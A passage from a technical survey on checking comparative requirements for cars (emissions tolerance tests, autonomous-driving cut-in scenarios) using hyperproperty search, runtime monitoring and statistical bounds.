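The failure still depends on assuming that one recorded drive represents everything the car can do on the official cycle. If a repeat of that cycle had produced 404 mg/km or more, the 584 mg/km result would have had a match within 180 mg/km, and the car would have passed that test. The assumption is fairly reasonable for an engine, since emissions that more than double on an identical cycle would themselves be suspicious. It is much less reasonable for human drivers in a cut-in, because the same careful driver may stop in time one day and not the next.

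The 2019 method left open which test drives to choose. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) added a search for them. They first replaced the ∃ in one of the two conditions with a check of each run on the finite list of standard runs. Each drive then gets a score for how far it is from a violation. A program repeatedly changes the speeds at random and mostly keeps the changes that lower the score. An authority could search for dangerous cut-ins in a similar way.

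The search needs hundreds or thousands of drives, too many for a real car, so the researchers ran it on a model's predictions, based on recorded trips in two Audi A6s. For the 2020 car, the model predicted 86 mg/km on the official cycle, and the tolerance of 88 set the limit at 174. The search found a cycle with a predicted 182 mg/km. For the 2021 car, the model predicted 9 mg/km, with a tolerance of 40, and a hundred searches of up to 3,000 steps each found nothing above 11 mg/km. Neither result establishes whether the car itself would exceed the limit, because the researchers left driving these cycles on a test bench for future work. Even a large search can also miss violations confined to a narrow range, like the 2 cm range of gaps at 12.1 metres per second.

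### Checking a vehicle in service

Testing can continue after approval, with a *monitor* that checks each new recording. The monitor finds a breach of the comparative requirement only after a crash, but it covers scenarios that nobody thought to test. According to *Runtime Verification* (2026), Pnueli and Zaks introduced the central concept, *monitorability*. A requirement is monitorable if, after any sequence of observations, further observations could still lead to a final verdict of "met" or "violated".

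Many requirements with a ∀ followed by an ∃ aren't monitorable. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) proves this for formulas of the form ∀π ∃π′. G F, where F here is a condition on the current states of the two traces. Suppose every drive needs a counterpart that brakes exactly when the first does not. After any finite number of recordings, the monitor can't rule out that the remaining drives include every possible pattern of braking, in which case the requirement holds. It also can't rule out that all drives brake at the next step, in which case none has a counterpart and the requirement fails.

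The theorem has two exceptions. If a trace can always serve as its own match, the requirement is true without any test drives. This happened to the comparative requirement when its formula left out the label for the reference driver. If some state can't have a match in any trace, a single recording containing that state proves a violation.

Stucki and colleagues get around the problem by letting the monitor analyse the system's code. Their example is a privacy rule that programs should collect only data they use. Suppose a program requests two numbers and returns the first. The monitor records two runs in which the second number was 1 and 2, then uses a solver to check whether any choice of the first number would make these two values lead to different outputs. The solver proves that none would, so the program violates the rule. Watching the program from outside could never have shown this.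 If the solver can't decide, the monitor reports "unknown". A monitor for the lenient reading could work in the same way, by recording a crash and then trying to prove that the driver program avoids it on every run.

Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, generalize this by separating the traces a monitor observes from those a *generator* constructs for comparison. A driver model is a natural generator because it takes the recorded scenario and returns the reference driver's runs. If ∀ applies only to the observed traces and all other traces come from a generator, the monitor can detect violations but can never confirm the requirement unless it is trivially true. The monitor can safely report a breach of the lenient reading even if the generator returns extra runs, but not if it leaves any out.

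One case study has a structure like the comparative requirement. It checks whether the operations that several programs perform on shared data have the same effect as performing those operations one at a time in some order. The system may never run them one at a time, just as the vehicle never drives like the reference driver. A finite recording has only finitely many possible orders, so a monitor can try them all. The experiments covered security and concurrent software, not vehicles.

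If the reference driver is a program, a monitor can check each drive separately and then delete the recording. But if the reference is a growing collection of human drives, the monitor has to keep every crash by the car, because under the strict reading a crash that no human has avoided so far becomes a breach as soon as someone avoids it in the same scenario. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) analyzes how hard it is to recheck such a log. If the log is stored as a tree, in which drives share only their beginnings, the extra memory needed grows only logarithmically with the log's size, however often ∀ and ∃ alternate in the formula. Merging identical endings as well saves space, but it makes the check coNP-complete for ∀∃ formulas, because a small diagram can then represent exponentially many drives.

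### What statistics add

Statistical evidence can put an upper limit on how often breaches occur, for a given distribution of scenarios. If an authority draws 3,000 cut-ins at random from the traffic on a particular motorway and finds no breach, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of cut-ins there lead to one. At two cut-ins an hour, that still allows a breach every 500 hours, and the figure may not apply to another road. Even if the sixteen simulated fatal conflicts were a random sample, finding no breach would only show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below about 17%. The probabilistic reading needs many repetitions of the same scenario. In the 26 m cut-in, where the reference driver crashes about 96% of the time, the vehicle would have to crash 71 times in a row before the authority could conclude, at the usual 5% level, that it is more likely to crash than the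 driver.
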